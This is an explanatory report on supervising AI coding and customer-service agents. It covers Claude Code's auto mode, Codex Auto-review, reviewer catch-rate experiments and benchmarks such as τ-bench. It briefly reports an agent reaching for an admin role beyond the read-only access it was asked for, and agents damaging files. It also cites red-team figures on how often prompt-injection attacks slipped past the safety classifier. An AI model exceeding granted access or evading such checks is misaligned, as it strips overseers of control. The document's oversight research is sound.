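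Until 2026, the main option for programmers tired of approval prompts was to turn them off. Cursor had a setting, at first called "YOLO mode", that let its agent run commands without asking, and Google's Gemini CLI offered a similar option in 2025. That year Microsoft's VS Code editor, where many programmers use Copilot, also added a setting to approve tool calls automatically. Claude Code's equivalent was called "dangerously skip permissions". These settings were optional, and they removed the approval step without assigning it to anyone else.

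Anthropic and OpenAI then gave the job of approving actions to another model. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks actions before they run and is meant to block those that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. Anthropic extended auto mode in stages over 2026.

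| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Auto mode opens as a research preview on the Team plan |
| 10 July | Auto mode becomes generally available in Claude Code |
| 14 August | New Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode |
| 22 October | Anthropic announces that most Claude apps on these plans will start new sessions in auto mode from the following week |
| By 23 November | Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan |

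In late September, customers on the Enterprise plan and those who reached Claude through an API key or a cloud provider still started in manual mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* later listed auto mode as the built-in default for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code, from version 2.1.283 onwards. Users can still choose manual mode, and administrators can turn auto mode off. In *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026), a practitioner warns that a team which never touched its settings may now have an agent that edits files and runs commands without asking, even though nobody on the team chose this. Claude Code shows a notice the first time the default applies, but one programmer can dismiss it without the team having agreed to the policy.

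According to Alders (2026) in *Claude Code*, an earlier release, on 1 July, let Claude continue if the user did not answer its question within 60 seconds. Alders calls this a "misfeature". In Baum and Laux's terms, the timer turned the user from a gate into a switch. By late September, Anthropic listed the tool Claude uses to ask these questions among those that no mode approves automatically.

OpenAI released a similar check for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the internet. When it needs to go outside those limits, a second agent decides whether it may. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the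 sandbox and 720 would have required a person's approval. The second agent approved 713 of the 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

OpenAI says Auto-review changes the reviewer without widening the agent's permissions. But it checks only actions that would leave the sandbox, so a bad edit to a file Codex is allowed to change goes unreviewed. By May, most of OpenAI's internal usage of the Codex desktop app, measured in tokens, ran in this mode. It was still optional for customers that month. According to *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026), Codex sent approval requests to the user by default.

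### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the new default partly with usage figures. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March. Anthropic argues that such a high rate suggests many people approve by reflex. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they review plans more carefully.

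We can't tell from an approval rate how carefully people review unless we also know how many requests deserved approval. If 97% of an agent's actions are fine, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 97% of them. OpenAI's reviewer agent approves about 99% of requests, and OpenAI presents that as evidence that the reviewer doesn't obstruct work. Measuring what people miss takes an experiment with planted mistakes, such as Anthropic's with 1,053 paid testers.

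The comparison with plans has a similar weakness, because a plan contains many decisions and a prompt usually contains one. Suppose a user would reject 3% of individual decisions, and rejects a plan if it contains any decision they would reject. If a plan has 16 independent decisions, the user accepts it with probability 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, and so rejects 39% of such plans without reading them any more carefully than prompts. Real decisions aren't independent, and some users reject a plan only because they have thought of something better. Users may well read plans more carefully, but the difference in rejection rates doesn't prove that they do.

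The settings that people chose are stronger evidence that permission prompts weren't working as intended. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed every command that starts a program such as Python, which can then do nearly anything. Permission checks were bypassed from the start in 25% of interactive sessions, although Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated environments. Some of those sessions may have been in such environments.

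OpenAI reports similar habits among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. This makes it less likely that Anthropic's figures reflect a quirk of Claude Code or unusually careless customers. But both companies have a commercial interest in reducing approval prompts, because prompts annoy customers and an agent that runs for hours does more work that customers may pay for. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, but these users may have been more productive before they adopted it.

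The effect of auto mode therefore depends on what a person was doing before. It replaces a human check with an automatic one for someone who carefully read every prompt, but it adds a stricter check for someone who let Python run freely, because auto mode sets such broad rules aside. The new default changes least for people who had already chosen to bypass the checks, since their own setting still takes priority, though Anthropic may ask them once whether they want to switch. It automatically moves people who never changed the setting, including those who were still reading the prompts.

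### Less supervision or later supervision

Some supervision has moved to plans and results. Anthropic reports that Adobe's engineers receive finished pull requests from agents in auto mode, and that agents at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, work overnight and leave pull requests for review by morning. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. According to *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the study found that people make about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude does about 80% of the execution.

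Reviewing results can be better than reviewing actions. A programmer who reads one finished change and runs the tests may learn more than one who approves 80 commands without knowing what they will produce. But some mistakes don't appear in either the plan or the result. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The plan could have read "set up billing access", and the finished setup would have let people see the bills. Auto mode caught the mismatch, which a person could otherwise have found only by checking the permission itself.

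Late review also lets small misunderstandings grow. The Thoughtworks programmer often had to correct an agent that had misread an incomplete request, and preferred to do so at the start. An agent that runs overnight can build eight hours of work on a misreading. The programmer worried most about code that worked but would be hard to change later, since tests would not reveal the problem and a team might not notice it for weeks or months.

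The person may also review a description of the result instead of the result itself. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* calls this "summary substitution" and recommends giving reviewers the actual changes, test results and logs. It also suggests that teams measure review time per accepted change, rework and missed defects. These measures would help show whether supervision has moved or decreased. The figures on prompts, plans and interruptions can't show this, because a user who stops approving commands might read the final code closely or merge it unread.

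The October extension makes auto mode available to people who may have no tests to run and no version history to restore. Anthropic states that the data behind the August decision are specific to Claude Code. People do use the chat apps for serious work. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that more than half of roughly 250,000 conversations in Claude's chat and coding products involved delegating consequential tasks. Users can review a spreadsheet or draft contract before using it, but an email sent by the agent reaches the recipient before the user can review it.

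The same is true of most customer service, where the finished work is a refund or a refusal that goes straight to the customer. So the habits of experienced programmers are weak evidence that a shop can stop checking individual cases, even if those programmers supervise their agents well.

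## Experiments on whether reviewers catch mistakes

To find out how many mistakes reviewers miss, experimenters plant some and record who stops them.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They answered permission prompts while doing coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

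The testers stopped the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers stopped. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
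| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the check could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed. The commands that the check allowed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too, and a person answering a stream of prompts adds very little protection beyond the check.

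Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Vigilance research would predict a decline like this, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the command appeared. Testers who had answered 50 prompts by then may have clicked through prompts quickly from the start.

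### How far the result applies

The testers had less reason to be careful than most programmers, because the code wasn't theirs and nothing in the vendor's test environment was worth protecting. But even if programmers stopped dangerous commands three times as often when working on their own code, they would stop only 41% of them, less than half the check's rate. Dangerous commands are also presumably much rarer than one per session in real work, so programmers have less reason to expect them.

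The choice of commands may matter more. The study used clearly dangerous commands, which auto mode is designed to block. Programmers also reject commands that are safe but wrong, such as the one that raised a memory limit instead of fixing the underlying problem, but the study did not count those rejections in their favor. Auto mode's check can do much worse on less clear-cut cases. On the deliberately ambiguous tasks in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, compared with the 17% Anthropic had reported for ordinary use.

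A catch rate is also hard to interpret without the false alarm rate from the same experiment, since a check that blocked everything would catch 100%. Anthropic doesn't give a false alarm rate in its account of the experiment. It does report that auto mode blocked something in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, and calls this evidence that the check is "doing real work", but some of those blocks may have been mistakes.

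Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, in the article that announced the new default. An outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which gives some protection against bias. But the article doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was or how closely the commands matched what Anthropic had built the check to catch.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A harm score of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions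 with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Unlike the experiment, these sessions are realistic, but they are observational because users chose how to approve actions. Auto mode was still optional in May and June. A programmer working on a live database may have kept manual approval because a mistake there could do serious damage. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both methods were equally good at preventing it. Auto mode could also look worse than it is, if people used it for longer tasks with more chances to go wrong.

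The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm is equally common in both modes. Anthropic would need to report the total number of sessions in each mode to rule this out.

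### The 11% that gets through

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, responded a day after Anthropic announced that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He agrees that people who have to approve every few steps stop paying attention, and that auto mode is a better solution. But he wants more independent confirmation of its safety, especially against prompt injection, where someone plants instructions for the agent in material it reads.

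Anthropic had commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test this. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks bypassed. Most of the resistance therefore came from the models, and we can learn little from the test about what auto mode added. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, separately built attacks to find the check's weaknesses. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were unusually malicious, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

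The 11% miss rate matters more when each miss can do more damage. If a company's agents attempted 100 dangerous commands a year, reviewers like the testers would let about 86 through, and auto mode would let 11 through. That's a large improvement, but one of those 11 could still delete the only copy of a customer database. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which protects the company even when every reviewer misses the mistake.

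Anthropic also advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. The human catch rate of 13.6% casts some doubt on this advice, but the experiment didn't measure how well programmers do when they set aside time to examine one important change, which is a different task from answering a sixtieth prompt as a tester.

### Programmers reviewing finished code

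Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied tests in two, and had a silent defect in the other two. Code with a silent defect passed the tests but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers warned the programmers in the instructions that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

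The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the reviewers tried to check the work beyond running the required tests, but they often chose the wrong check. One task was to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

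Across all the tasks, the programmers tested a risk related to the requirements in 40 cases, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of those 35 cases they didn't recognise the problem, and in another four they recognised it but didn't manage to fix it. A company that measures oversight by counting how often its reviewers run a test or open a file would therefore overestimate how much they catch.

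More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many defects people fixed.

The 39% isn't directly comparable with the testers' 13.6%, because the mistakes were of different kinds. The programmers fixed 75% of the defects in the refund task but only 8% in another, so a different selection of tasks could have produced a very different average. The same applies to Anthropic's selection of commands.

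### Checking research and office work

Programmers can at least run the code, but someone who asks an agent to look something up may have only the agent's account of what it did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check such accounts. They used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that browses the web. In the first of three studies, twelve employees of a technology company asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of twelve completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer.

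The researchers then designed a display to make errors easier to find. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve new participants judged whether finished answers were correct. They were right 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the old one, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful difference. Participants found errors faster with the new display, but when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The study is too small for precise estimates, but it gives a reason to test a review screen before relying on it.

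Participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. The agent's steps in the kettle example would also look reasonable to someone skimming them, since only the date it counted from was wrong.

Office workers in a larger experiment noticed even less. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people tasks such as ranking job candidates, preparing a medical report and answering email, with help from agents that the researchers had tampered with. The researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Among people who had seen only a general warning at the start, 8.6% said yes or weren't sure. The figure was 20% with a reminder beside every response, and 25% when an alert interrupted people at a suspicious output. Even with the alert, only about 17% identified what had gone wrong.

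These rates measure how often people noticed problems caused by deliberate tampering, and ordinary mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. The paper also gives two different sets of group sizes, so the small gap between the reminder and the alert deserves little weight. Still, the tasks resemble checking an AI draft before it goes to a customer, and most people missed the problem under every kind of warning.

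### Who gets the final decision

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments, found that people and AI systems working together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations did better when people outperformed the AI system alone, and worse when the AI system outperformed people.

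This comparison is demanding because a person working with an AI system can do worse than the system alone and still do better than an unaided person. The experiments also covered many kinds of task, so the average is a poor guide to any particular one. But the pattern suggests that a company should find out whether a person or the AI system is better at a decision before choosing which can overrule the other.

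Anthropic's results show how much this choice could matter. If a command runs only when both the tester and the check allow it, the two stop 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the tester can overrule the check, and decides exactly as in the experiment, 800 of the check's 937 blocks are lost. The remaining 137, plus the six commands that only the tester caught, make a total of 143 stopped. People might think harder after seeing a block. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, alerts helped, but most people still noticed nothing wrong.

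A shop could let employees stop refunds that the agent proposes, but require a second look before they release one that an automatic check has blocked. Employees should have the final say on tasks they do better than the agent, such as judging whether a photograph shows courier damage.

### Designs that could raise the catch rate

Reducing the number of prompts is the simplest change. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that approving actions automatically inside a sandbox cuts Claude Code's prompts by 84%. A session with 60 prompts would then have about 10, so the user would see only as many as testers saw early in a session, when they caught the largest share of dangerous commands. Even then, testers caught only about 17%. Users would still miss most of the dangerous commands unless they also read the remaining prompts more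 carefully, which the experiment didn't test.

Clearer prompts might help reviewers catch more mistakes with the attention they have. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had auto-approve on, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do to the files, with some reports in both groups. The reports don't show how often clearer prompts would have prevented the damage, but the idea is sensible. An employee can check little in a prompt that reads "refuse £40 refund". Adding "delivered 20 March, claimed 10 April, limit 30 days" would let them see that the claim was made in time and the agent is wrong to refuse it.

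Experienced developers do much of their supervising before the agent starts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 who set limits in advance and planned the work with the agent, as well as monitoring it and reviewing the results. Interviews can't measure whether this works, but planning has some experimental support. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The agent took fewer problematic actions when people supervised it through plans, but people weren't correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they appeared. Plan review therefore seems to prevent mistakes more than it helps people catch them, so a company that adopts it still needs some way to stop the agent.

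Li and colleagues tested risk-based alerts, which interrupt people only when something looks suspicious. The alerts helped most when the answer was easy to verify. The share of people who noticed a problem rose from about 10% to 50% for a web search, but only from about 8% to 15% for a travel booking, which took more work to check.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes risk-based screening as the only approach claimed to combine high security with few interruptions, but says no company had adopted it in a product. Auto mode, then in preview, is similar, although it usually blocks the action before asking anyone. Both depend on an automatic system recognising the risk. People won't be alerted to the mistakes it misses, and frequent false alarms could teach them to dismiss the alerts.

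A warning's effect may also fade quickly. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the researchers call the result suggestive.

People can also supervise too cautiously. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who watched an agent use websites avoided more of the manipulative designs that push visitors towards unwanted choices, often by stopping the task when the agent behaved unexpectedly. They also reported more mental effort and became less aware of the designs. This kind of supervision would have a good catch rate, but an employee who stopped every doubtful refund would leave many customers waiting for money they were owed.

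Feedback is more promising. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers how well their solutions had done. The share of silent defects the programmers fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the next three tasks. They chose better tests and understood the results better, though they didn't check more often. The study had no group that went without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tasks.

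A shop could give its reviewers similar feedback by planting known mistakes in their queue, with safeguards to keep any from reaching a customer. Because reviewers miss some of the agent's errors, the error rate they record is too low. The shop could correct it by dividing it by the share of planted mistakes they catch. This correction works only if the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

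## Tests with simulated customers

A company can also estimate an agent's error rate before customers use it. Testers write cases with known right answers and have a language model play the customer. No employee helps the agent, so the test measures how well it handles each case from start to finish.

### How τ-bench works

The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench, where τ (tau) stands for "tool-agent-user". Sierra, which builds customer-service agents for other businesses, released it in June 2024 with two settings, a shop and an airline.

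The agent is given a written company policy and tools for looking up and changing records in a database. A second language model plays the customer. Its hidden instructions describe who the customer is and what they want, and tell it to reveal information gradually. The two exchange messages, and the agent uses its tools, until the customer ends the conversation. A program then compares the final database with the correct one, which the designers worked out in advance. For some tasks, it also checks whether the agent told the customer a required fact.

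In the kettle example, the hidden instructions would describe the cracked base and tell the simulated customer to ask for the £40 back. The database would hold both dates, the policy would include the 30-day rule, and the correct final state would include a £40 refund. An agent that counted the 30 days from the order date would refuse the refund and fail. The test would catch this wrongful refusal, which a permission prompt for payments would miss.

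Nobody has to judge the conversation, so the grading is consistent and takes little work. But an agent passes if it records the refund, even if it is rude or reveals another customer's address, because neither changes any records.

### Succeeding every time

In the first tests, agents built on GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's best models in 2024, succeeded on fewer than half the tasks. They were also inconsistent. On the shop tasks, their chance of succeeding at the same task eight times in a row was under 25%.

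That second figure is called pass^8. More generally, pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent trials of the same task, averaged over tasks. If p is the agent's chance of success on a task in one trial, then

pass^k = the average of pᵏ over all tasks

The value depends on how the failures are spread. All three agents in this table succeed 90% of the time on average.

| How often the agent succeeds | Average success | pass^8 |
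|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 43% |
| Always on half the tasks, 80% of the time on the other half | 90% | 58% |
| Always on nine tasks in ten, never on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

If every kind of request is equally common, each agent fails one customer in ten. A shop using the third agent can find the kind of request that always fails and send it to an employee. But the first agent might fail on any request, so the shop can't pick out a safe set to leave unchecked. Trying each case once before launch would also mislead the shop, because the first agent would pass nine cases in ten and later fail some customers on those same cases.

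A reviewer can hide this inconsistency. If a reviewer caught and corrected 80% of the first agent's failures, the agent's success rate would rise to 98% and its pass^8 from 43% to 85%. The arithmetic is the same as for a task with many steps, except that k is the number of customers with the same problem.

Testers estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in three out of four runs of a task. Three of the six possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so the task contributes 50% to pass^2.

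### When the customer must act too

In τ-bench only the agent can change anything. But someone whose phone has lost its connection may need to restart it or turn off airplane mode, which the agent can't do for them. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom setting in which the simulated customer has a simulated phone and 30 tools for operating it. At the end, a program checks whether the phone works.

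GPT-4.1 succeeded on 74% of the shop tasks and 56% of the airline tasks, but only 34% of the telecom tasks. When the researchers removed the customer and let the agent operate the phone itself, GPT-4.1 did 18 percentage points better, and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, did 25 points better. Some of the failures therefore came from guiding a person rather than from working out the repair. Agents also tended to do better with a simulated office administrator who was comfortable with phones than with a retired librarian who got flustered.

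Models have since come close to the maximum score. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, listed two models at 99.1% in its *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models.

Some of this improvement may come from training on similar tasks. The telecom tasks are public, and Barres and colleagues describe an earlier project that generated training conversations for τ-bench. So the scores are good evidence that agents can guide a customer through a repair, but weaker evidence that they would get 99% of a real phone company's cases right. Even at 99.1%, an agent that handled 1,000 such cases a day would get about nine wrong.

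### Long policies and phone calls

Many companies' rules are spread over hundreds of documents. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built a banking setting with about 700 such documents. To handle a disputed payment, the agent may have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. Some tools are mentioned only in the documents, so the agent has to discover them there. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), the setting has 97 tasks, and GPT-5.2 plays the customer.

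Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, which announces the new version, reports a best score of about 25%, also from GPT-5.2. When the testers gave the agent exactly the documents it needed, performance rose only to about 40%. Search therefore doesn't explain most of the remaining failures, because the agent had the right rules and still took the wrong actions.

Scores have doubled since then, but they are still far below the telecom results. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* put Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. An agent working alone at that level would mishandle about half of these cases.

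Many real requests are easier. A shop with a two-page refund policy may learn more from the shop tasks, while a bank should give more weight to the 51%. A company would learn even more from test cases based on its own rules.

Phone calls add another source of error. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on 278 tasks from the shop, airline and telecom settings. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text, while voice agents completed 31–51% with clean audio and 26–38% with background noise and varied accents. If an agent mishears one letter of an email address, it may fail to confirm who is calling, and everything after that fails too.

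Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best voice score rose from 30% for a model released in August 2025 to 67% for one from April 2026. The calls were all in English and the accents came from speech software, so Sierra describes the absolute numbers as indicative.

### When the answer key is wrong

These scores also depend on the designers' answers being right. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, from a university project that tests agents, reports known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Some have wrong answers, some contradict the airline's policy, and some are too vague to have one right answer.

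*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an Amazon study, describes one task from each setting that an agent would have failed by following the policy. The shop's policy allows a customer to exchange an item only for a different option of the same product, but the answer key required an exchange for the identical option. The airline's policy allows compensation for a delayed flight only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking, but the key required a $150 certificate for a customer who wanted to do neither.

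Faults like these in the answer key matter more as agents improve. A few wrong answers in the key barely affect what a company should conclude about an agent that fails half the tasks, but they might account for most of the failures of an agent that fails 5%. An agent that scored 100% on a faulty key would be more worrying, because it must have broken the policy to match the wrong answers.

Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* drops the faulty tasks and keeps 26. This makes the test fairer but coarser, since each task now counts for almost four percentage points. Sierra instead repaired tasks in all three older settings, using Amazon's audit and corrections from others, including Anthropic. Scores on the original tasks are therefore not directly comparable with scores on the repaired versions.

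### CRMArena-Pro

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, built a test that covers a wider range of office work. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 kinds of task in customer service, sales and price quotes. The test uses two Salesforce systems filled with invented records, one for a company that sells to consumers and one for a company that sells to businesses. In the single-turn version, the agent gets one request and gives one answer. In the multi-turn version, a simulated user gives incomplete information at first, and the agent has to ask for the rest.

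Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score in both single-turn settings, completing 58.3% of the consumer-company tasks and 54.1% of the business-company tasks. In the multi-turn version, its scores fell to 30.0% and 35.1%. Its score on consumer-company tasks that consisted of following a set workflow fell from 90% to 40%.

The researchers read 20 of Gemini's failed conversations and found that Gemini hadn't obtained all the information it needed in nine of them. The simulated user had made a mistake in only one. Models that asked more clarifying questions tended to score higher. An employee who knew the business might notice a missing detail when reviewing an agent's draft, but an agent working alone has to notice it without that help.

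CRMArena-Pro also tests whether agents refuse to reveal confidential information, such as another customer's email address or order details. A database comparison can't detect this, so a language model judged the responses instead. In the business setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 0.4% of single-turn requests. With instructions to decline such requests, it still refused only 24.2%, and its score on ordinary customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%.

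All these results are for models available by spring 2025. Current models would probably do much better, given how much telecom scores have risen since then. The 35% is useful mainly as evidence that a model can do well when it has all the information and badly when it must get some from a person. That gap may have narrowed too, so a company should run both versions of the test on the model it plans to use.

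### How real customers differ

*τ²-Bench* and CRMArena-Pro both suggest that dealing with a person is hard for agents, but both use a language model to play the person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulators as the customers in τ-bench, over 165 tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative, wrote too much alike, and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people, so the paper calls simulation an "easy mode". Simulated customers also gave more positive feedback than people did.

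Other studies had similar results. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were politer than people and asked more questions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes work by Naous and colleagues, who trained a model to simulate users from what real users wrote in conversations. AI assistants did substantially worse with this more realistic simulator. The survey also reports that simulators imitate some demographic and dialect groups better than others. An average score could therefore hide a much lower success rate for customers whom the simulator imitates badly.

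Simulated customers can also make an agent look worse than it is. Barres and colleagues had people read conversations and mark the simulator's errors. They found at least one error in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of shop conversations and 16% of telecom conversations. Most errors were harmless, but in 13% of the airline conversations an error made the agent's task impossible. Agents still did better with simulated customers than with people, so the excess cooperation seems to have outweighed these errors overall. This might not hold for another simulator.

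A simulated customer also can't lose interest. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that τ-bench's customer has a fixed goal and is instructed to end the conversation only after reaching it. If an agent wrongly tells a real customer that the kettle claim is too late, the customer may believe it and leave. The simulated customer has reason to keep asking, which gives the agent another chance to notice its mistake. Replacing the simulator with paid participants doesn't fully solve this problem, because they are also pursuing an assigned goal and haven't lost £40 of their own money.

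The tests also end when the conversation does, so they miss later problems. Suppose an agent records a refund correctly but doesn't mention that the money takes five days to arrive. The customer writes again on day three, annoyed, and an employee has to deal with it. A database comparison still counts the first conversation as a success. The retrial rate is the share of customers who contact the company again about the same problem within a set time. Measuring it, or whether customers come back to the shop at all, takes trials with real customers.

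### Whether the agent asks for help

Most of these tests give credit only for cases the agent completes without help, although a company may care just as much about whether the agent escalates when it should. Suppose one agent handles 80 of 100 solvable cases correctly and gets 20 wrong, while another handles 75 correctly and passes 25 to an employee. The first agent gets the higher completion score. But if a mistake costs $50 and an escalation costs $5, the first agent's mistakes cost $1,000 and the second's escalations cost $125.

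τ²-bench comes closer to measuring this, because some telecom tasks are impossible for the agent alone and require a transfer to a human. An agent that keeps trying fails these tasks, while one that transfers every customer fails the rest. But the tasks treat the need for help as a property of the problem. They don't give credit to an agent that could have solved a case in principle, realises that it is about to get it wrong, and hands it over. A better test would also count how many of the agent's would-be mistakes it escalated, and how many cases it escalated needlessly.

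Cuadron and colleagues used a fixed rule rather than relying on the agent's judgement. Before any action that changes a record, a second model describes the action in plain language and asks the customer to confirm it. Such actions made up only 14–18% of steps, so the customer wouldn't have to confirm often. The researchers combined this confirmation step with reminders of the rules and a way of trimming long conversations. On the shop tasks, the combination raised the success rate of one model, Qwen3-Thinking, by about 11% relative to its earlier rate.

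They chose these actions because mistakes in them seemed to decide whether a task failed. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing record-changing action cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for each extra or missing lookup. The scoring explains part of this difference, since the test checks the final records and a lookup can't alter them, though a bad lookup can still cause a bad change later.

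A simulated customer also answered the confirmation requests. It had its goal in writing and no reason to rush, unlike the testers in Anthropic's experiment. Real customers might confirm a wrong booking without reading the details. The rule would also miss the wrongful refusal in the kettle example, as a permission prompt for payments would.

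## Field experiments in customer service and sales

Trials with real customers can measure ratings, purchases and repeat complaints, which simulated customers can't provide. Companies have tested three arrangements: an employee answers with the help of AI drafts, an AI agent answers while an employee supervises, or an AI system answers alone. Most trials compared one arrangement with ordinary service rather than with the other two, and most tested models from 2024 or earlier.

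### Employees who answer with AI drafts

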